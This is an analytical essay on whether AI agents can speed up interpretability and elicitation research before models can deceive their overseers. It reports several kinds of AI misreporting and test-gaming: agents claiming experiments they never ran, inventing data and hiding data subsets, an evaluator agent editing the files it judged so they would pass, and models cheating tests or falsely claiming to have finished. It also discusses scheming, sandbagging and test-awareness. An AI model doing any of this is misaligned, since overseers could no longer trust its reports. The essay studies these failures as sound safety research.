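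Feature labelling was an early success for AI partly because the work of preparing one set of instructions is spread over millions of features. People also leave most of the labels unchecked. The formula works less well for research that nobody would do by hand, such as the 1,408 investigations of Gemma's odd behaviour. For these, it is more useful to ask whether the results were worth the hours people spent.

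### Checking a study by running its code

The checking term links usefulness to checkability, since a result that people could check in principle may take too long to check in practice. An AI system that did the checking could reduce this cost. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built one for interpretability research, called MechEvalAgent. It runs on Claude Code and examines a study's plan, code and data as well as its written report. It fills in a pass-or-fail checklist on three subjects:

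- **Coherence:** whether the code carries out the plan, and whether the results support the conclusions.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether a second agent that can't see the report gets the same results.
- **Generalisability:** whether the findings also hold for a new model, new data or a related task.

Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 studies. An AI research agent produced 20 of them, half by replicating published work and half by investigating open questions, such as which circuits process sarcasm. People wrote the other ten. Three of the paper's authors filled in the same checklists by hand, one person per study.

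MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of the checks. Versions that couldn't run the code, or could read only the report, agreed about 45% of the time on average, roughly the rate expected from coin flips. The 80% figure is hard to interpret alone, because an evaluator that passed everything would agree with the reviewers on every item they passed. The fault counts are more informative, since MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 faults that the reviewers found, plus 51 that they missed. If all 51 are genuine, it caught 86% of the known faults and the reviewers caught 63%. The human judges rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system.

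Many of the faults are hard to spot in a written report. In a replication of the IOI study, the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although by its own measure the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In a study of unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. A study of acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it reran the work. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not disclosed this.

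In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, Chenhao Tan (2025) describes an agent that claimed to have run ablation studies, which remove a component to see what changes. Its code contained no such experiment. Another agent "validated" a circuit by checking whether its components appeared in a list, without running the model. A reader who trusted either report would wrongly believe that someone had tested the cause of a behaviour.

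More than 90% of the studies across the whole sample failed at least one reproducibility check. Some of these failures are minor, and the scoring rule made failures more likely, because Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times and failed an item if any run failed it. An evaluator that wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time would do so in at least one of three independent runs 14% of the time. The human-written studies had real faults too. One lacked the code for two of its published experiments, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open.

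The human evaluations took 2.2 hours per study on average, whereas MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for a study by an agent and about an hour for one by humans. This could save time, but people can't yet leave the checking to it. It missed 20 faults that people found. In one case, an agent had reported a neuron's score as general support, though the score came from a translation task alone. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating to justify a pass. Stricter instructions and access limits mostly stopped this, but it still occasionally altered code that it was supposed to copy exactly. Tan acknowledges that the team doesn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

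The checklists also do not assess whether a study's question and approach were worth pursuing. Bai and colleagues leave judgements of novelty and contribution to people, and the agents failed at those judgements in a more open-ended test.

### Two research questions with little human help

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, graphics processors, web access and $3,000 for model fees. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

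Both questions involve a model's internals, but neither is about hidden knowledge. The first asks whether a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behaviour, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The agent had to find a way to shift chosen traits, test whether the traits could be combined, and see whether they affected a behaviour it hadn't trained for.

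The second concerns models such as TabPFN, which predict labels for new rows of a table when given some labelled rows, without further training. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed when the new data differs from the labelled data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data changes without hurting accuracy. It could use the model's activations and gradients, and had to explain why its method suited this kind of model in particular.

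The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected at least one agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. The only technical problem people had to fix was a bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents.

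Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The persona agent had chosen five traits, including "cheerful" and "verbose", for no principled reason. It trained models on text typical of a trait and measured success mainly by counting words typical of that trait, so the measure was close to circular. Its training data was small and partly handwritten, and the reviewer thought this was largely why it failed to produce the harmful behaviour it set out to study. It also found that changing the weights worked no better than steering the activations when both methods had the same capacity, which left little reason to prefer its approach.

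The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none of them helped, and concluded that such signals offered no advantage. Its reviewer called this reasoning "proof by example". The agent instead proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions and closely resembled earlier methods. The alarm's AUROC was 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones.

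The work had some value. The TabPFN reviewer knew from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, and the paper confirmed it. The persona agent found that a model can pick up the style of misaligned answers without becoming broadly misaligned, which its reviewer considered significant. But a short note would have been enough to report either finding.

### What a supervisor might have changed

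The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. The agents went wrong when they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had 110 hours left before the original deadline. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model fees.

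Each research agent could also send drafts to a separate reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A supervisor might have taken a few minutes on the second day to tell them to get better data and start again.

During the runs, Kirgis and colleagues intervened only to patch a bug, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for clearer writing. Their experiment shows that almost no steering was too little, but it didn't test how much would have been enough. People also did considerable work outside the runs, writing the questions, setting the budgets, revising the agents' instructions after pilot runs and reviewing the finished papers in depth.

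Opus 4.8 agents did much better at fixing misbehaviour, where they could test each method against a fixed measure of success. On the persona and TabPFN questions, the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and whether a disappointing result came from a bad idea or a weak experiment. This suggests that people contribute most when no score can replace their judgement, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

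A repeat of the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had much the same problems. This agent did find and use a dataset with a real change in it, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a very small sample, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. They also co-authored the evaluation, whose core team includes researchers known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have released the reviews. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the agents' own reviewers also rejected every draft and the main complaints are specific enough for other experts to check.

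### What interpretability groups report

In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes several months of its own work with agents, when Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were in use. The post gives no figures for time saved. Goodfire released a tool for research agents with the post, so it had some interest in presenting agents as useful.

Its best example involves an SAE for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. The agent was given the model, the SAE, the genome of a bacterium and some example code, and had to look for interesting features. It found one that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers had already reported the same feature in their paper. The agent could therefore make a real discovery with little direction, but the people who recognised its value already knew about the feature.

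Goodfire's main complaint is that agents are too optimistic. One agent couldn't download a dataset, so it proposed graphing the trend it expected. Others described an F1 score of 0.5 as a "meaningful signal", emphasised the one input in 100 that gave a positive result, or accepted perfect accuracy that was due to a bug. A graph of invented data can look like a real one, so catching these errors takes more than reading the conclusions.

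By contrast, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study dropped their ambitious claims too readily. They reported negative results, and the logs showed no significant attempts to make results look better than they were. Subagents misreported or made up results in five cases, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught each one. Newer models may be more honest, or the instructions may explain the difference.

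Goodfire says human verification is the main bottleneck in scaling up agents' experiments, and Tan said in 2025 that the difficulty had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. These accounts aren't fully independent, because Bai and colleagues built their research agent on Goodfire's tool, Scribe. Goodfire uses a second model to criticise the first one's experiments, a less formal version of what MechEvalAgent does. Goodfire's researchers also spend more time planning, writing down their reasoning and supervising.

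Goodfire recommends giving several agents the same open question, since the work is worthwhile if any one of them finds something useful. But someone has to recognise the useful result, which was the weak point when Anthropic pooled its auditing agents. Checking ten studies would take 22 hours at Bai and colleagues' average of 2.2 hours each. Goodfire also argues that unchecked experiments are less of a burden than unchecked software because researchers can carry on without them, but this holds only if nobody builds on the results before they are checked.

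### The laboratories' own measures

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on the share of their AI research that AI systems now do. Neither set includes a separate figure for interpretability.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. This measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved. More usefully, the paper reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from an hour of debugging, and it leaves out failed tasks, on which people may have wasted time.

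OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. That probably removed a lot of open-ended research, where it often takes months to tell whether an idea has worked. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI divides the work by phase, such as design or analysis, rather than by field.

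AI agents also appear to save people time. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that agents have taken over some work that used to interrupt people.

Anthropic rates tasks from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without people. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, according to Anthropic's post, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to AL4, where Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic calls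 the index a prototype, based it on internal records such as Slack messages, and found no fully autonomous area.

The 26% figure describes who does the work, not how many hours of supervision it takes. The only separate figure Raj reports for safety research is for computing power. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven work. These figures don't show how much of the safety work was interpretability.

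Faster agents can also shift the delay to another part of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic compared this to Amdahl's law, a formula for the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If running experiments takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project gets 1.8 times faster. Even instant experiments would only double the project's speed. The formula also assumes that the agents' work needs no extra checking.

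None of the studies or company reports discussed here measures how much faster interpretability or safety researchers work with AI. Wen and colleagues come closest, remarking on how quickly they could verify the agents' methods, but they gave no hours and had an automatic score to help them. Researchers' own estimates of their speed-up may not be reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys that ask for such estimates.

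## Does AI help with elicitation arrive before models can deceive their overseers?

The bootstrapping argument requires AI systems to improve elicitation methods before they can mislead the people who rely on those methods, regardless of exactly how many hours they save researchers. AI began helping with simple tasks, such as labelling features, years ago. But the argument depends most on extracting knowledge from a model that conceals it for reasons of its own. Nobody has yet shown that AI helps with this, or that it will while people can still trust the results.

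### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. **Usefulness.** At some point, AI systems improve elicitation methods faster or further than people would without them.
2. **Trust.** At that point people can rely on the work, because the systems are honest or because people would catch the errors that matter.
3. **Sufficiency.** The resulting methods are good enough for the next, more capable generation of models, and they are ready before developers deploy it.
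4. **Repetition.** The same holds for every later generation.

The evidence on usefulness bears directly on the first premise and slightly on sufficiency. The method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 brought no clear gain, so a method that works on small models may not work on large ones. The evidence has almost no bearing on trust, and repetition concerns models that don't exist yet.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), describes a plan of this kind. In it, an initial agent that isn't *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective) helps produce evidence that its successor isn't scheming either. The successor does the same for the next agent, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that if each increase in ability is small, the current agent can do the research needed for the next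 step. But small risks add up over a long chain. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is about 60%.

The time available for each step also matters. Barez and colleagues write that methods for understanding models have lagged behind their capabilities, and that the gap may widen as models grow. This is a general judgement rather than a measurement. If it is right, AI help has to close an existing gap as well as keep up with new models.

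### When honest help isn't enough

The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report assumes that the assistants are honest, so it accepts the trust premise, but it disputes the sufficiency premise. Christiano and colleagues reach this objection through a series of attempts to train an honest reporter for the SmartVault.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first proposes having a person operate the vault and try to fool observers. The operator knows what really happened, so the operator's labels are better than an observer's. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer might check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nobody had tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates this observer would now give wrong answers in training. But a dishonest reporter could still pass by checking all 100 weaknesses, and it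 would miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person understands.

The next idea is to have AI assistants discover such facts and teach them to the operator, who can then stage and label those attacks as well. The counterexample is that the vault's AI learned to predict well through gradient descent, and research that people can follow may need more computation to reach the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take far more computation to train.

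The amount of computation matters because the goal is a method that needs only slightly more than training the vault's AI without any safeguards. Suppose that assistants able to explain everything the vault's AI knows would need ten times as much computation as the vault's AI. A developer who could add only 10% would get only some of the explanations. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person would then look honest in training but still miss the attacks that nobody had explained.

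One reply is that this is a worst case, and that for a particular model the missing knowledge may be small or the developer may be willing to spend more. A better reply is that the counterexample concerns only one use of AI help, teaching people about the world so that they can label harder cases. Most AI systems that work on elicitation study the model instead. An assistant wouldn't need to teach anyone about transistors to find a training method that favours the direct translator over the human simulator.

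Christiano and colleagues allow for this possibility. They imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us the code. Working out its rules from inside the universe might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might match its parts to familiar things within a few years. This didn't satisfy them, because they wanted to know how people would recognise that a proposed match was correct. So AI help with studying the model may avoid the cost problem, but people still have to check the answer.

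### A minimal researcher and an ignorant client

In 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and later a co-author of Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, proposed an easier target, which he called a "minimum viable product" for alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). This would be a system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best researchers, since it could work faster and try many ideas at once. It also wouldn't have to reveal everything it knows, as long as it sometimes said something helpful.

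Leike's optimism rests largely on the claim that judging an answer is easier than producing one for many tasks, including alignment research. He repeated this claim in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. His strongest argument against sceptics is that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, they can't adopt good proposals from human researchers either.

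Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, identifies a gap in this reasoning. Researchers judging a colleague's work usually have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. They may have no such reason with an AI system, so a review that is good enough for human work may be too weak for the same work from an AI. Leike himself also pointed out that most empirical alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that speeds up one will probably speed up the other. Better elicitation methods could then arrive at the same time as the models that require them.

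John Wentworth is more pessimistic. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he writes that people who delegate this research to AI are like a client who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert's skill doesn't help, because the client doesn't know what to ask for and can't tell a good result from a bad one.

In one of his examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan. A colleague uses an interpretability tool to examine the model's internals and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and trusts the answer. The tool worked, but the answer had nothing to do with the plan. A better tool wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in the question,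 and no one noticed a failure that would have prompted them to fix it.

A reviewer replies below the essay that Wentworth underrates how much easier it is to follow an idea than to invent it. If people could never follow ideas they couldn't have invented, someone who had solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else. But the reviewer concedes that an AI system trained to explain itself clearly might do so on topics that people can test, and non-experts couldn't tell whether it also did so on alignment.

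The evidence supports a position between these. Wen and colleagues could verify their agents' methods quickly with the help of a score, but the people who reviewed interpretability studies for Bai and colleagues had no score and missed many faults. This fits fairly well with Wentworth's own view that people who delegate should learn more about alignment themselves, and that even partial understanding helps.

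### "Useful" has no single date

These writers mostly discuss AI research help as a whole, but AI has become useful for different tasks at different times. Language models have labelled features since 2023. Agents that run whole investigations came about two years later, and so far their advantage has mostly been volume. In 2026, agents improved training methods where they could use an automatic score to see what worked, but agents that had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer a question wrote papers that reviewers clearly rejected.

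Carlsmith's essay helps explain this order. It sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In *number-go-up* work, people ask whether a score improved.
- In *normal science*, they judge experiments, predictions and rival explanations.
- In *conceptual* work, they can't run a decisive experiment or check a proof, so they have to think and argue.

Carlsmith expects automation to be hardest where people have the weakest record of telling good work from bad, as in philosophy and forecasting. Elicitation research includes both this harder, conceptual work and normal science. He lists the ARC report, which defined the elicitation problem, as conceptual, and counts auditing games and circuit analysis as normal science.

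Labelling features and running audits are valuable, but they apply existing methods on a larger scale. The bootstrapping argument requires better methods, so AI systems have to improve a probe or a training procedure. This kind of help may be enough if people can supply a test that really measures whether a model reports what it knows, and the 2026 results suggest that agents can provide it. Otherwise, AI systems have to help design the test, which is the task where their record is weakest and where people would find it hardest to notice a mistake.

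### Can better evaluations extend graded work?

Wen and colleagues give the most optimistic answer. They argue that automating research is already practical when results can be scored automatically, and that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would allow automation of other research too. A method that works without seeing the true answers might also work where nobody has them. They think the main bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

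Carlsmith similarly argues for using empirical work to improve evaluation. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could plant errors in philosophical arguments and test whether people who missed them can find them with AI assistance. Or they could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones, and use the result to predict its behaviour on problems too hard to check.

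In all these experiments someone knows the answer, and people have to assume that the model behaves the same way when nobody does. That assumption is reasonable for a model that is merely inexperienced, but a model that conceals things could answer the easy and harder problems honestly because people can check them, and lie on the rest. Carlsmith accepts that his easy-to-hard test doesn't work on schemers.

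For deception, researchers may lack even the easy problems. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as *strategic* deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely.

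Many test models give false answers without trying to deceive anyone. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably learned a reflex, without any aim of making Alice believe something. A model told to act as a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere.

Doubtful labels can add noise to a benchmark and also make it favour the wrong detector. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector which recognised every case of strategic deception might not react to reflexes at all. If 90 of the 100 "deceptive" examples in a benchmark were reflexes, this detector would score 10%, while one that recognised only reflexes would score 90%. An agent told to raise the score would discard the first detector, which is the one people need.

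They consider five ways around the problem:

- detecting statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent;
- taking labels from the model's written reasoning;
- fine-tuning models to deceive;
- collecting natural cases;
- hoping that detectors trained on simple cases will also work on complex ones.

Each seems valuable to them, but insufficient alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues took the first route when they chose to detect knowing falsehoods.

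AI help could reduce the shortage of examples. To tell whether a model's behaviour is a reflex or part of a plan, Smith and colleagues recommend changing the prompt to alter what the model believes, then observing how its behaviour changes. CHIVE's agent already runs such experiments cheaply, and thousands of them could produce more trustworthy labels. They would work only while the model can't tell them from ordinary use. Better evaluations can therefore probably let researchers grade somewhat more of their work, but they can't supply the correct answers for facts that only the model knows.

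### Where usefulness and checkability meet

Whether a result is useful is separate from whether it can be checked, but an unchecked result counts as help only if there is some other reason to trust the system that produced it.

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it, and shows that each affects the other. A manager's review might catch every accidental bug in an employee's code but miss bugs the employee hid. The review is adequate only if the manager also has reason to believe the employee isn't hiding any.

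A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a share *q* of an agent's results have a serious flaw, reviewers catch a flaw with probability *c*, and they accept every sound result. The share of accepted results that are flawed is

q(1 − c) / (q(1 − c) + 1 − q)

With q at 20%, this gives:

| Chance that reviewers catch a flaw | Flawed share of accepted results |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8% |
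| 20% | 16.7% |
| 0% | 20% |

The first row might describe accidental mistakes and the second row hidden ones. The agent is wrong equally often in both, and the reviewers work equally hard. In the last row, review achieves nothing, so the result depends entirely on how often the agent is wrong. People would want to use elicitation methods to check whether they can trust such an agent, but the agent is supposed to be improving those same methods. To avoid this circularity, people need an independent reason to trust the first AI helpers, such as that they are too weak to deceive anyone.

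Bowkis and colleagues argue that the catch rate can fall without any intent to deceive. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice but leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make kinds of mistakes that reviewers don't expect, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. If so, an AI system could produce misleading research before it can deceive anyone, and people would have less time to get useful help from AI than if deception were the only danger.

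Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people add up the evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be about 5%. Papers by humans share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the same model writes all ten. They give an argument for this but no measured comparison.

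Graded work avoids some of these problems. Chen and colleagues cite a similar warning about tasks that are hard to supervise, and reply that they used fixed benchmarks to judge whether a method worked. They still found cheating in 2.4% of cases, which they excluded. Their reply is sound for the failures they studied, but covers only what the benchmarks measure.

### What models already misreport

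Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from developers' system cards. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks encourage cheating, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. The rates also count only misreporting that the developers detected, so they don't show how well a model could hide it.

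Claude Mythos 5.2 sometimes seems to recognise when it is being tested. A model that behaved well only during tests would need this ability, but suspecting a test isn't necessarily a sign of deception.

Opinions differ on how close models are to deliberate, sustained deception. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that then-current models were scheming. Later that year, Smith and colleagues wrote that models showed early signs of being able to scheme, and that training had not reduced the rate of scheming to zero. Bowkis and colleagues add that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in their reasoning. This gives people some time, but they can't count on later models doing the same.

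### Shared abilities, different orders

Carlsmith doubts that an AI system capable of serious science would have to scheme. A system could work towards short-term targets even if the field has a long-term goal, and interpretability research may not require much awareness of the system's own situation. This seems right for labelling features or tuning a probe.

The argument is less convincing for designing tests. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. A useful agent has to understand why this is a mistake, but the same understanding leaves it better able to notice when it is being tested itself. Similarly, an agent that can predict which errors reviewers will miss can correct those errors or leave them in.

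The abilities overlap to different degrees in different tasks:

| Task | What useful help requires | What undetected misreporting requires |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a feature | Seeing a pattern in text | Knowing which labels people won't test |
| Improving a probe | Good ideas and many trials | Getting past a test on new data |
| Reporting an experiment that nobody reruns | Running the experiment properly | Writing a plausible report |
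| Designing a test for concealed knowledge | Understanding how a model could hide what it knows | Much the same understanding |

AI can become useful for work on probes well before it can misreport results undetected, because researchers can check the probes on fresh data they have held back. In experiments that nobody reruns, the ability to misreport undetected can come first. The agent that claimed to have removed components from a model, when its code had not, needed no skill at running the experiment. Tests for concealed knowledge are the worst case for the bootstrapping argument, because the ability to help with them and the ability to misreport their results undetected probably develop at about the same time.

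These dates aren't fixed, because better oversight makes misreporting harder to hide. If an early AI system helps build a tool that reruns every experiment, the third task in the table becomes safer to delegate. This small-scale bootstrapping can work even if nobody finds a general method for eliciting knowledge. Carlsmith suggests that people could even use research from a scheming model if they could check the output thoroughly and prevent the model from doing harm in other ways, but he considers this dangerous and would prefer another plan.

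A scheming model could also sandbag, hiding how useful it is by withholding good research. This is harder when the research is scored automatically, because people can train the model to raise the score, and easier when nobody knows how good the work could have been. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents stopped looking for new approaches with most of its time left. Poor judgement is a good explanation for that agent, but sandbagging would be harder to rule out if a much more capable model did the same.
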